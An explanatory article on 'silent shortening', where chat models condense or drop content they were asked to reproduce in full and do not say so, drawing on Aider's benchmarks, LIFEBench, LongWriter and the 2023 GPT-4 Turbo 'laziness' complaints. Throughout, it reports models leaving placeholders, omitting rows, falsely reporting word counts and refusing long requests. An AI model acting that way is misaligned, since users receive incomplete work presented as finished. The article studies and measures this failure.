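# Silent shortening: why chat models condense data they were told to reproduce in full

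## What silent shortening is and how it differs from an error of accuracy

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer requests in conversation. In a reproduction task, the user gives the model existing material and wants all of it back, either word for word or in another format with every item kept. Examples include correcting the spelling in a contract, changing one function in a program, and reformatting a list. Silent shortening is a failure at this task in which the model returns less than the full content, by ending early or by condensing, and does not tell the user.

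Suppose a hospital technician pastes a 200-row table into a chat window. Each row lists one device's inventory number, type, room, price, currency and maintenance note. The technician asks for every row as JSON, a text format in which each row becomes a block of labelled fields. The model returns 150 blocks. Every value in them matches the table, and the file opens without an error, but nothing in the answer indicates that 50 devices are missing.

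User forums and research papers commonly call this behaviour "laziness". Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, use the word for answers that end prematurely or cover only some parts of a request. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models keep to a requested length, uses the phrase "lazy strategies". The word describes the output and isn't evidence of a motive. When Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words. When they added an instruction to be exhaustive, it wrote 988, so it was able to produce the longer text. But they also raised the randomness setting between the two runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction, and on a different prompt the same change made the answer slightly shorter (269 words against 299).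 They suggest that training had taught the model to prefer brevity, but their experiment did not test this.

### How an answer comes to an end

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The context window is the text available to the model during this process. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models, the window includes the model's response. Anthropic gives a capacity of up to one million tokens, depending on the model. The technician's table would take perhaps 10,000 tokens as JSON, so lack of room is an unlikely explanation in that example.

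A model's vocabulary includes an end-of-turn token. Generation stops when the software picks it, and nothing in this basic procedure compares the answer with the request. *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example, a controller that raises the score of the stop tokens at each step and leaves every other score alone. If *m* is the gap between the highest-scoring token and the best stop token, the controller adds *g* × *w* × *ℓ* × *m* to the stop token's score, where *g* grows with the model's uncertainty about the next token, *ℓ* grows with the length of the answer so far, and *w* is a fixed weight. Because *m* cancels out, the stop token gets the highest score exactly when *g* × *w* × *ℓ* is greater than 1, a condition that has no term for what the answer has covered.

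In an audit of 17 prompts, the controller ended eight answers early. Each exactly matched the beginning of the answer the model would otherwise have given, and seven stopped mid-sentence. The missing text contained 56 sentences, all with new content. The audit shows that a model can produce an ordinary stop token at a point unrelated to whether its answer is complete. However, this was an artificial intervention on a small open model, so it does not show that commercial models stop in the same way.

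The system can also cut an answer off before the model finishes it. A developer who calls a model through its API, the interface for other programs, sets an output limit in tokens, and generation stops when the answer reaches that limit. The API response includes a stop reason, a field that records why generation ended. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, `max_tokens` means that the answer hit the output limit, and `model_context_window_exceeded` means that it filled the context window. In both cases, Anthropic recommends telling the reader that the output is incomplete. The value `end_turn` means that the model "completed its response naturally", and Anthropic advises using the response. Both the 150-row answer and a 200-row answer would carry `end_turn`, so the stop reason would not distinguish them.

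Training shapes the score of the end-of-turn token, as it does the score of every other token. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate example answers, including where those answers end. They train a second model, called a reward model, on judgements about which answers are preferable, then use its scores to guide further training of the chat model.

### Four forms

Sometimes the model writes a placeholder where the content should be. After twenty blocks, the technician's file might contain the line "remaining rows follow the same pattern". Programmers complained of similar placeholders in code in 2023 and 2024. This is the least silent form of shortening, since an attentive reader can see the placeholder. It still counts as silent shortening if the model presents the file as finished, because the model has marked a gap without admitting that the task is incomplete.

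A paraphrase is harder to spot. If the maintenance note "battery fault on 3 May, fuse replaced, retest due in June" becomes "repaired", the fault, the date and the retest are lost, but counting the rows would not reveal the loss because all 200 are still present. Alyosify and colleagues observed something similar in ordinary answers. When they told three open models to be concise, the answers shrank by 36 to 50 per cent because the models wrote different, smaller answers, not because they left out repetitions. However, those models were composing text and had no source to preserve.

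The model may also return a sample of the items, such as one device of each type. Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for eight to ten challenges in aligning AI with human values. It gave five, without indicating that it had stopped early. This is only one prompt, and it again asked the model to compose text rather than reproduce data. A user who asked for at least eight items can also easily notice that there are only five. A sample from 200 rows is more misleading because it can include every type of device and so look complete.

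Finally, a continuous stretch can go missing. In the example, the model drops the end, rows 151 to 200. Had it dropped rows 101 to 150 instead, the first and last rows would both match the source, and a quick comparison of the two ends would miss the gap. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a recent case of missing rows. Models had to write one row of symbols for each of 7,627 events in short narratives, but the rows from a DeepSeek model add up to 7,067, which is 560 too few. Truncation and early stopping are both possible causes, and the row count alone is not enough to distinguish them.

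### Precision, recall and neighbouring failures

Two measures from information retrieval make the difference from an error of accuracy exact. Precision is the share of output items that are correct. Recall is the share of source items that appear correctly in the output. For the technician's file:

precision = 150 correct rows ÷ 150 returned rows = 1.0

recall = 150 correct rows ÷ 200 source rows = 0.75

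When a model leaves out rows it was told to reproduce, the task has failed even if everything in the file is correct. A check that looks up each returned row in the source will find no mistake, however many rows are missing, because it covers only the rows the model included.

Researchers often combine the two measures into one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The file scores 0.857. A file with all 200 rows present and 29 of them wrong scores 0.855, so F1 alone barely distinguishes the two files, although the first needs additions and the second needs corrections. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses F1 to score the extraction of facts from medical records, but for the models' written reasoning it also reports coverage, the share of the record's medical concepts that appear in the reasoning. This is recall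 with the source text as the standard. The paper's classification of errors also lists omission and incompleteness separately from hallucination, which usually means content that a model invents.

The table applies both measures to the technician's request under different failures. The figures are illustrative.

| Outcome | Rows returned | Precision | Recall | Why generation ended | Notice to the user |
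|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent shortening | 150 correct | 1.0 | 0.75 | model's own end | none |
| Hard truncation | 150 correct | 1.0 | 0.75 | token limit | in the stop reason |
| Announced shortening | 150 correct | 1.0 | 0.75 | model's own end | in the answer |
| Refusal | none | undefined | 0 | model's own end or a safety filter | in the answer or the stop reason |
| Corruption | 150 correct, 50 wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | model's own end | none |
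| Invented content | 200 correct, 50 invented | 0.8 | 1.0 | model's own end | none |

Silent shortening, hard truncation and announced shortening have identical scores. They differ in how the answer ended and whether anyone told the user. Hard truncation usually shows in the stop reason, and often in the text too, such as when a row breaks off halfway. But a chat product may hide the stop reason from the user, and a truncated answer can then look much like a silently shortened one. The remedies still differ, because a higher length limit helps only when the limit cut the answer off.

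If a model truthfully says that it has shortened its output, the user can ask for the rest. The lazy strategies that Zhang and colleagues found in 26 models included outright refusals and false claims of being unable to follow the instruction. When the requested length was 8,192 words, such strategies, including premature endings, affected on average more than a tenth of answers. In another experiment, they had models append a word count to their own text. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported counts that matched the instruction even when the text did not. If the technician's file opened with "All 200 rows are below", that sentence would not be evidence that the file was complete. If rows were missing, the answer would still be a case of silent shortening, with a false statement added.

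When people speak of errors of accuracy, they usually mean corruption, in which an item is present but wrong. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured corruption separately from deletion. They had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields and then reverse each edit, so a perfect model would restore the original. For a recipe, they counted ingredients and steps before and after. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and all remaining damage, such as 200 g of butter becoming 800 g, to corruption. The damage was mostly deletion in weaker models and mostly corruption in the strongest models they tested.

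That result suggests that omission matters less as models improve, but the counting method limits what we can conclude from it. If a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the count stays the same, so the method records the loss as corruption. It also records corruption when a cooking step shrinks from three sentences to one. Some of what Laban and colleagues call corruption may therefore be silent shortening by paraphrase, but we can't tell how much from their two categories. Their tasks also required restructuring a document, which is harder than returning it unchanged.

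### When an omission does no harm

The sentence "Anna ordered tea and Ben coffee" leaves out a verb that every reader can supply. Linguists call this ellipsis and consider it acceptable only if the missing words can be recovered from an antecedent. Alyosify and colleagues applied this principle in a second piece of software, which hides redundant sentences from the reader while the model generates its answer as usual. The software compares each new sentence with those already displayed. If it closely resembles one of them, a separate classifier estimates the probability that the two most similar displayed sentences imply the new one. If that probability is 0.5 or higher, the software may hide the new sentence. The designers exempted code, table rows and any request for verbatim text from the start.

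Even in ordinary answers, the researchers judged that 59 per cent of the 936 omissions they read lost content or damaged the form of the answer. In one recurring case, several entries in a list of names included the sentence "It is a unisex name." The classifier treated the later sentences as implied by the earlier one, even though they referred to different names. Raising the threshold to 0.99 left the harmful share almost unchanged. Restrictions on scope helped, above all the requirement that only text within the same list item could justify leaving something out of that item. With these restrictions, 37 of 363 omissions in two new tests were harmful, or about one in ten. The readers belonged to the research team, and the models were small.

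Suppose that the currency column in the technician's table reads EUR in all 200 rows. If the model drops the column and writes above the data that all prices are in euros, a reader can restore every missing cell. The reader loses no information, though the omission still departs from the request and can break a program that expects the field in every block. Now suppose that the model prints EUR in rows 1 to 150 and leaves the cell empty after that. The reader can't tell from the output what currency row 151 uses. A reader would guess euros, which is right for this table but would be wrong for one whose last rows list devices bought in Switzerland. As with the unisex names, the mistake is to treat a fact about one item as a reason to omit the same field for the next.

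A unique record cannot be reconstructed from the rest of the data. If row 163 describes the only defibrillator in the east wing, no one can work out its room, price or last repair date from the other 199 rows. If the inventory numbers are consecutive, a reader of the shortened file might notice that they stop too soon, but still couldn't recover the missing records. The technician, who has the original table, can restore them once someone notices the gap, but a colleague who receives only the JSON file cannot.

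## Reports of unfinished output and the first measurements

In November 2023, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of its GPT-4 model with a longer context window. The same month, users of ChatGPT, the company's chat product, began to complain about unfinished work. Sherry's *ChatGPT Is Showing Signs of Laziness* describes a Reddit thread in r/ChatGPT by a user who had asked for a spreadsheet of 15 entries and eight columns, or only 120 cells. ChatGPT replied that the full extraction "would be quite lengthy", offered a file with a single entry as a template, and left the other 14 to the user. Even if that entry was correct, recall was 1 ÷ 15, or about 0.07. This was announced shortening, since the user learned of the gap from the answer itself.

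Programmers described a less open version of the problem. Some who had received whole code files from ChatGPT a few weeks earlier now got a fragment and were asked to write the rest themselves. Others got files with placeholders in them. Aider is an open-source program that developers use to edit code with language models. Its *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) gives the example of a function containing only the comment "implement method here". If the function previously had a working body, saving the new file over the old one deletes that code.

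Hundreds of Reddit users joined the thread that Sherry describes, but their complaints varied. One complained that ChatGPT had accepted four of the five options in a multiple-choice question. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, cites users who had asked for a short summary and received an essay. The posts show that many people were dissatisfied and that some received incomplete output, but not how many answers were incomplete, and "lazy" was loose enough to cover answers that were too long.

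### OpenAI's replies and the January update

On 7 December (8 December UTC), OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" through the ChatGPT account on X. It wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that "this certainly isn't intentional". According to Sherry, the account then explained that only a subset of prompts might have got worse, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice such patterns.

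If the statement is accurate, no update to the model between 11 November and 7 December caused the complaints. But the statement leaves open whether the November model was less thorough than its predecessor from the start, and it does not mention the hidden instructions that ChatGPT adds to a conversation. According to another December post, separate training runs, even on the same data, can produce models that differ in writing style, refusals and test results, so a new version might behave differently without anyone intending it. Nagpaul attributes both this post and the acknowledgement of 7 December to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but an archived copy shows that the acknowledgement came from the ChatGPT account.

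Some users suspected that OpenAI was shortening answers to save money. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run. Shorter answers cost less to generate, but that is not evidence that OpenAI shortened them for that reason.

On 25 January 2024 OpenAI announced a new preview model, `gpt-4-0125-preview`. By then, more than 70 per cent of requests from its GPT-4 API customers went to GPT-4 Turbo. The company wrote in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that the new model completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". It published no figures for either model. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* notes that it also gave no details of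 the fix. On 4 February, Altman wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy".

The January announcement also introduced a model name, `gpt-4-turbo-preview`, that always points to the latest preview. A developer who used that name could therefore get a new model without changing any code, and a complaint about "GPT-4 Turbo" does not identify which version produced the answer. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who had studied changes in GPT-4's behaviour, told CIO Dive that such changes could break software that depends on a model's output.

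### A benchmark for missing code

Aider's author had already built a test of the problem before the January update. Aider's older benchmark of 133 short Python exercises was of little use because GPT-4 Turbo left out code on only two or three of them. Those exercises had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. The author therefore searched nine popular open-source Python projects for harder refactoring tasks, according to Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*.

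A script found 89 suitable files. Each contained a class (a named group of functions and data) with a fairly long function inside it. The model had to move that function out of the class, keep its name, and update the lines that called it. The author picked functions that did not depend on the rest of the class, so the task was close to cutting and pasting. This benchmark is the closest of the early measurements to a reproduction task, because the model must copy existing code to a new place without losing any of it.

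To check the result, the benchmark uses Python's own parser, which turns a program into a tree with a node for each element, such as a variable or a calculation. An answer passes if it meets four conditions:

- the edited file is valid Python
- the function now stands outside the class
- the moved function has approximately as many nodes as the original
- the class is still there and has shrunk by about that number of nodes

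Python's parser discards comments, so a function reduced to the comment "include original method body" has almost no nodes and fails the test. For the same reason, the test would miss the loss of explanatory comments. It would also miss a lost line of code if the node count stayed close enough. The author calls it a basic sanity check, not a rigorous test.

He tallied lazy comments separately by counting new comments that contain an ellipsis ("…"), a method he mentions only in passing. This count would miss placeholders without an ellipsis and code omitted without any comment.

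The benchmark compared two ways of writing an edit. In Aider's older format, the search/replace block, the model quotes the passage to change and then writes its replacement. The newer format is based on the unified diff, a standard notation for changes between two versions of a file. A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign marks a line to add, and unmarked lines stay as they are:

```
 def describe(device):
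-    return device.room
+    return device.room + ", " + device.type
```

Standard diffs also give line numbers. GPT models handled these badly, so Aider prompted the model to leave them out and located each change by searching for the old lines.

The November GPT-4 Turbo passed 20 per cent of the tasks with search/replace blocks and 61 per cent with unified diffs. The number of tasks on which it wrote lazy comments fell from 12 to four, which is the "3X" in the article's title.

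The pass rate measures much more than laziness. On 89 tasks, the two scores correspond to about 18 and 54 passes, a gain of 36. Only 12 tasks had lazy comments under the old format, so at least 24 of the new passes came from tasks without them. In some of those tasks the model may have dropped code silently, and in others it may have written a complete edit that the software could not apply. The published figures do not separate these cases.

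The older GPT-4 model of June 2023 also improved, from 26 per cent with the old format to 59 per cent with the new one. With the old format, this model from before the complaints scored only six points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, which had prompted them. However, its context window was too small for 28 per cent of the files, so it could not have scored above 72 per cent. Its scores rise to about 36 and 82 per cent if we count only the files that fitted, but these are not directly comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's scores, which include the largest files. The results are consistent with a decline between June and November but do not establish one.

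### Why a machine-readable format might help

To explain the result, Aider's author conjectures that the diff format leads the model to write in the more exact style found with diffs in its training data. Programmers usually pass a diff to a program called `patch`, which applies the changes and tolerates few mistakes. A model writing a diff is therefore producing data for a program, whereas a model writing ordinary code in a chat is closer to addressing a person, who would understand "add logic here".

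This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. Aider's software also reads search/replace blocks, so the difference would have to come from what the model had learned to associate with each format. The author also reports that GPT models edited code worse when they had to wrap it in JSON, even though programs read that format too. He blames the extra punctuation that JSON requires around code, which produced invalid files. That could explain the low scores even if the model left out less code, but he doesn't report how many lazy comments it wrote when using JSON.

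Two other parts of the design probably raised the score. Aider instructed the model to rewrite whole functions instead of scattered lines, and removing this instruction increased editing errors by 30 to 50 per cent. Aider also repaired imperfect diffs, for example by finding new lines that lacked a plus sign. Switching off these repairs increased editing errors ninefold on the older benchmark. Neither feature depends on whether the model treats its reader as a person or a program. The fall in lazy comments is better evidence for the conjecture than the pass rate, although it amounts to only eight tasks.

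Aider's benchmark also tested some popular remedies. Users had reported longer answers when they told ChatGPT that they had no fingers or promised it money. Theia Vogel, a software developer cited by Sherry, found that answers were 13 per cent longer when the prompt offered a $200 tip than when it ruled one out. Aider's prompt told the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared truncated code. This lowered the benchmark score under both formats. The two tests used different tasks, but together they suggest that a longer answer may not be more complete.

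When OpenAI released the January model, Aider's author ran the benchmark again. *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model scored lower than the November model with unified diffs but higher with search/replace blocks, so a developer could have seen an improvement or a decline depending on the tool. The article's evidence doesn't establish the claim in its title, because it gives only pass scores for the January model and no count of lazy comments. Still, the mixed scores are hard to reconcile with a general fix.

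### The December test

By early December, some users had proposed that the model was imitating people who slow down before the holidays. The idea had some basis, since ChatGPT's hidden instructions include the current date and the model learned from text by people whose work varies with the season. Rob Lynch, head of product at a court-records company, tested the idea through the API. Willison (2023), a software developer, reproduced his summary.

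Lynch repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task, a machine-learning problem to solve without ready-made libraries. He varied only the date in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation, using either May or December. He collected 477 answers for each month. The mean length (his summary gives no unit) was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 212, or about 5 per cent. A t-test put the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large below 0.00000023.

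Attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. Sherry reports that Vogel also got longer answers for May, but gives no statistics. Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers do not follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that the t-test assumes. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes an attempt with 80 answers per month and a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. These two accounts may describe the same experiment rather than two independent failures to repeat the result.

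Arawjo's objection is weaker for samples as large as Lynch's, because the averages of several hundred answers are close to normally distributed even when individual lengths are not. The small replication's failure to find an effect is also weak evidence against Lynch. His figures imply that the lengths of individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 630, so the difference between months was about a third of a standard deviation. With the replication's 80 answers per month, a test would detect a real effect of that size only a little more than half the time. However, nobody confirmed Lynch's result with published statistics.

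Even if the effect were confirmed, it would explain little about unfinished work. The model was writing a program, and a program can be 5 per cent shorter without missing anything. Lynch did not report whether the December programs were less complete. A 5 per cent difference also can't explain a spreadsheet with only one of 15 entries.

### Later models

The complaints about GPT-4 Turbo did not predict how its successors would behave. GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which OpenAI released in April 2024, scored 34 per cent on the refactoring benchmark, and Aider's author called it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models by a significant margin. On the 133 short exercises it scored 62 per cent, against 63 to 66 for earlier GPT-4 models, a gap he thought was probably insignificant. Its weakness therefore appeared mainly in the larger files, which had more code to preserve.

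Three months later, Aider's developers found the opposite problem on the same benchmark. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote so much code that it was cut off at its limit of about 4,000 output tokens, which is hard truncation. The developers changed the software to let the model continue over several responses and join them together. Aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* (2024) reports that the score rose from 55.1 to 64.0 per cent, or from 49 tasks to 57. Sonnet also tended to rewrite nearly a whole file to make a few small changes, so the developers added instructions to discourage this.

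| Model | Condition | Tasks passed | Tasks with lazy comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | search/replace | 26% | not reported |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | unified diffs | 59% | not reported |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | search/replace | 20% | 12 of 89 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | unified diffs | 61% | 4 of 89 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, April 2024 | format not reported | 34% | not reported |
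| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mid-2024 | one response | 55.1% | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mid-2024 | joined responses | 64.0% | not reported |

Ma and Liu returned to the subject in December 2025. Besides the list and the essay described earlier, they asked GPT-4o about five topics in quantum mechanics. It answered in 313 words and missed two of the topics. DeepSeek's `deepseek-reasoner` answered the same prompt in 152 words and wrote only 130 words for the 1,000-word essay. When told to be exhaustive, it wrote 712.

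Ma and Liu conclude that laziness is pervasive, because every default answer in their results was too short or left out something the prompt required. But their results include only five default answers, from three prompts. The paper refers to three models and names two, without a dated version for either. It also reports no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much the answers would vary between attempts.

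The measure of completeness also has problems. Ma and Liu scored coverage mainly by looking for expected keywords. GPT-4o received a coverage score of 0.90 for the list even though it gave only five of at least eight items. They published coverage only for the default answers, so it is unclear whether the extra 662 words in GPT-4o's longer essay supplied missing content or just padding.

Another of Ma and Liu's experiments came closer to testing reproduction. They gave each model 12 facts or rules at the start of a long conversation, then added hundreds of words of irrelevant text at every turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after about 140 turns, and the DeepSeek model did after 200. Both could repeatedly return a short list in full, but 12 short facts take up only a few lines, so the result is little evidence of how the models would handle a table of 200 rows.

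### How often it happens

Among these early measurements, only Aider's counts of lazy comments cover enough tasks to calculate a rate. Twelve of 89 tasks is 13 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 8 to 22 per cent, and four of 89 is 4 per cent, with a margin of roughly 2 to 11 per cent. Aider's author chose these tasks because they tended to provoke lazy comments. On his short exercises, the rate was about 2 per cent, or two or three cases out of 133. These rates apply to one model from 2023 in one editing program, and they exclude code that the model dropped without leaving a comment.

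The Reddit complaints don't give such a rate, because users rarely post about a file that came back complete. A complaint about a 2025 or 2026 model would at least need to name the exact version, and even then it would show only that the failure happened once. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports missing rows from a DeepSeek model, which is firmer evidence that recent models still return too few items, although truncation could also explain the missing rows.

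To estimate how often the technician would lose rows, a researcher would have to submit the same 200-row table many times to a dated model version, count the rows returned, and record the stop reason for each answer. None of the early tests did this. Lynch repeated his request hundreds of times but measured only the length of the answers. Aider's author checked completeness but did not report stop reasons.

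## How the length of training examples limits the length of answers

A chat model learns to end its turn mainly in supervised fine-tuning. Each training example consists of a request, a good answer to it and an end-of-turn token. At every position in the answer, the training software computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. It then adjusts the model to make *p* larger. A 500-token answer therefore trains the model to continue at 500 positions and to end at only one.

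Suppose that the only clue available to the model were the length of its answer so far. Its best estimate of the chance of ending at position *t* would then be:

*h*(*t*) = number of examples that end at *t* ÷ number of examples that reach *t*

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the length of the answers in 180,000 chat examples used to train GLM-4, a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In 72 per cent of them the answer had at most 500 words, in 98 per cent at most 1,000, and in 99.9 per cent at most 2,000. Of the answers that went past 500 words, 93 per cent ended by 1,000, and of those that went past 1,000, 95 per cent ended by 2,000. The model therefore had only about 180 examples from which to learn how an answer continues past 2,000 words.

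A real model also uses the request and the text it has already written, so a request for a long essay can delay the ending. Zhang and colleagues tested this in LIFEBench by changing only the requested length and recording the probability of the end token in several open models. For requests of up to 2,048 words, a lower probability generally went with a longer answer, but for the longest requests the reverse was often true. Training examples become scarce at roughly those lengths, although the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

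Long examples can have even less influence on training than their number suggests. If developers average the loss within each example and then across examples, a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. Bai and colleagues found that this weighting weakened performance on long tasks, so they averaged over all tokens instead.

The context window does not correct this, because it only limits how much text the model can process. The technician's table has 199 places before the end where a block has just closed and the file could plausibly stop. If the end-of-turn token had a 1 per cent chance at each of them, and the software picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model would reach row 200 only 14 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 199). If the chance were 0.1 per cent, it would get there 82 per cent of the time.

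### Changing the longest example

Bai and colleagues first tested eight models. They wrote eight instructions, such as a request for an article on the history of the Roman Empire, and asked for lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. They set the output limit as high as each model allowed and checked that it had not cut off any answer. All eight models reached a maximum of about 2,000 words. When the requested length exceeded 10,000 words, the average length fell because the models refused more often.

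To find the cause, they trained GLM-4-9B, a small open model, on three versions of the 180,000 examples, removing answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively.

The comparison between the second and third versions is the most informative because they differ by only about 3,400 examples, or 1.9 per cent of the data, yet the maximum length doubled. A general loss of training data is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers removed the requests for long answers along with the answers themselves, so the experiment does not show whether the model learned to stop by about 1,000 words or never learned how to respond to a request for 4,000.

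Next, they tried to raise the limit. They had GPT-4o plan long texts and write them paragraph by paragraph, producing 6,000 examples, mostly between 2,000 and 10,000 words long. They added these to the general data and trained GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The new models could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in one answer. Fewer than 100 of the added examples had 20,000 words or more, so the new limit was again near the length at which examples became scarce.

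### Long examples that do not help

If the longest training example alone set the limit on answer length, training on any long text should raise it. Bai and colleagues also trained GLM-4-9B on 6,000 existing texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, for which another model had later written matching instructions. They scored answer length from 0 to 100, giving 100 to an answer of exactly the requested length and 0 to one less than a third as long.

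| Long examples added to the general data | Score when asked for 2,000–4,000 words | Score when asked for 4,000–20,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 0 |
| Existing texts with instructions written afterwards | 18.1 | 0 |
| Texts that GPT-4o wrote to real requests | 76.0 | 80.3 |

Training on existing texts paired with invented instructions did not help at all. Bai and colleagues blame the texts' poor quality and the difference between the invented instructions and what users really ask. Either way, the model must learn which requests call for a long answer, which long text alone does not teach.

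*Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70.9 per cent of the requests in the 6,000 successful examples did not state a length. In some of the others, the answer was far from the length requested. One user asked for a 50,000-word story, and the answer had 16,199 words. Training on such a pair teaches a model to end its answer normally after about a third of what the user wanted.

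Chen and colleagues kept only the 666 examples, out of 6,000, whose answers came close to a stated length. Training Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, on these alone raised its length score from 48.9 to 70.4. With 13,000 general examples mixed in, the score reached 75.6. Training on all 6,000, mixed with an equal number of general examples, had raised it only to 52.8. A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model how to write, so the model could probably already produce long text, and the training changed when it did so.

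They also state that only 0.1 per cent of answers in chat training data are longer than 2,000 words. This figure comes from earlier work on GLM-4 and matches Bai and colleagues' report that 99.9 per cent are no longer than that, so it is not an independent measurement. The share in other companies' data could be different.

### Length targets from 16 to 8,192 words

LIFEBench tested 26 models over a much wider range of lengths. Zhang and colleagues collected 360 tasks in English and Chinese, covering question answering, summarisation, reasoning and creative writing. They combined each task with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and asked for exactly, at most and at least each length, for a total of 10,800 requests.

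For exact lengths, the deviation *d* is the output length minus the target, divided by the target. The score is 100 × e^(5*d*) for answers that are too short and 100 × e^(−2*d*) for answers that are too long. An answer of half the target length scores 8, while one that is 50 per cent too long scores 37. Over all ten lengths, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average, 75.4.

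Many models exceeded short length targets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 23 words on average when asked for 16, and GPT-4o wrote about 287 when asked for 256. Models fell short of long targets. The table shows approximate average lengths, calculated from the published deviations for English.

| Words requested | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 950 | 960 | 890 | 1,080 |
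| 2,048 | 1,110 | 1,130 | 1,580 | 2,190 |
| 4,096 | 1,020 | 1,060 | 2,620 | 4,260 |
| 8,192 | 980 | 900 | 4,260 | 1,640 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1,000 words whether the request was for 1,024 or 8,192. A stopping point learned in training would produce this pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also fell short, but its answers kept getting longer as the requested length increased. The output of o3-mini dropped suddenly for a different reason. It openly refused many of the 8,192-word requests.

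Zhang and colleagues also count answers explicitly described as partial among their lazy strategies. They found these strategies by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "exceeds the capacity", which misses answers that end early without comment. The rate of lazy strategies, more than a tenth at 8,192 words, therefore excludes silent shortening, which appears only in the length scores.

The models may also misjudge how much they have written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports that three small open models estimated the length of their own output less accurately as it grew. In the two Qwen3 models, better estimates were associated with better control of length. Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to overestimate the length of their long answers, which could lead them to stop too soon. Miscounting and a learned stopping point could both contribute to the shortfall,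 and they are hard to distinguish with a test that asks for a number of words.

Zhang and colleagues cut source texts to under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000 words, or more than 5,000 words, and asked models for a continuation of a set length. Scores fell as the input grew in 21 of the 26 models. This is relevant to reproduction because a long output always comes with a long input.

### Endings learned before fine-tuning

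Zhang and colleagues disagree with Bai and colleagues and conclude that the weakness originates mainly in pre-training, the stage before fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They suspect that this collection contains too few long texts. They tested four base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned for chat, by putting a few examples in the prompt and asking for 8,192 words. Average lengths ranged from 567 words for GLM-4-9B to 1,090 for Llama-3.1-8B, and some answers contained refusals.

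The result shows that fine-tuning is not the only source of early endings. Fine-tuning still matters, because Bai and colleagues trained the same models, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write more than 10,000 words. The two findings are compatible if pre-training gives a model a tendency to stop early and fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken it. Preference training can move the stopping point again, for example through a length penalty.

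Preventing a model from ending its answer tests the role of the ending more directly. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for 20,000-word texts in 100 sections and repeated each request five times. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words and seven sections, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1,854 words and about 21 sections. Some answers stopped without comment, while others jumped from an early section straight to the last.

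Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, averaged only 445 words. The researchers then blocked its end token until it reached the final section, and made the next section's title more likely whenever the current section was long enough. The average rose to 15,651 words, and the quality score for stories remained at 86.7 out of 100. The model could therefore continue well past its usual ending. But the software also steered it from one section to the next, so blocking the end token may not account for the whole increase.

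### Output limits in 2026

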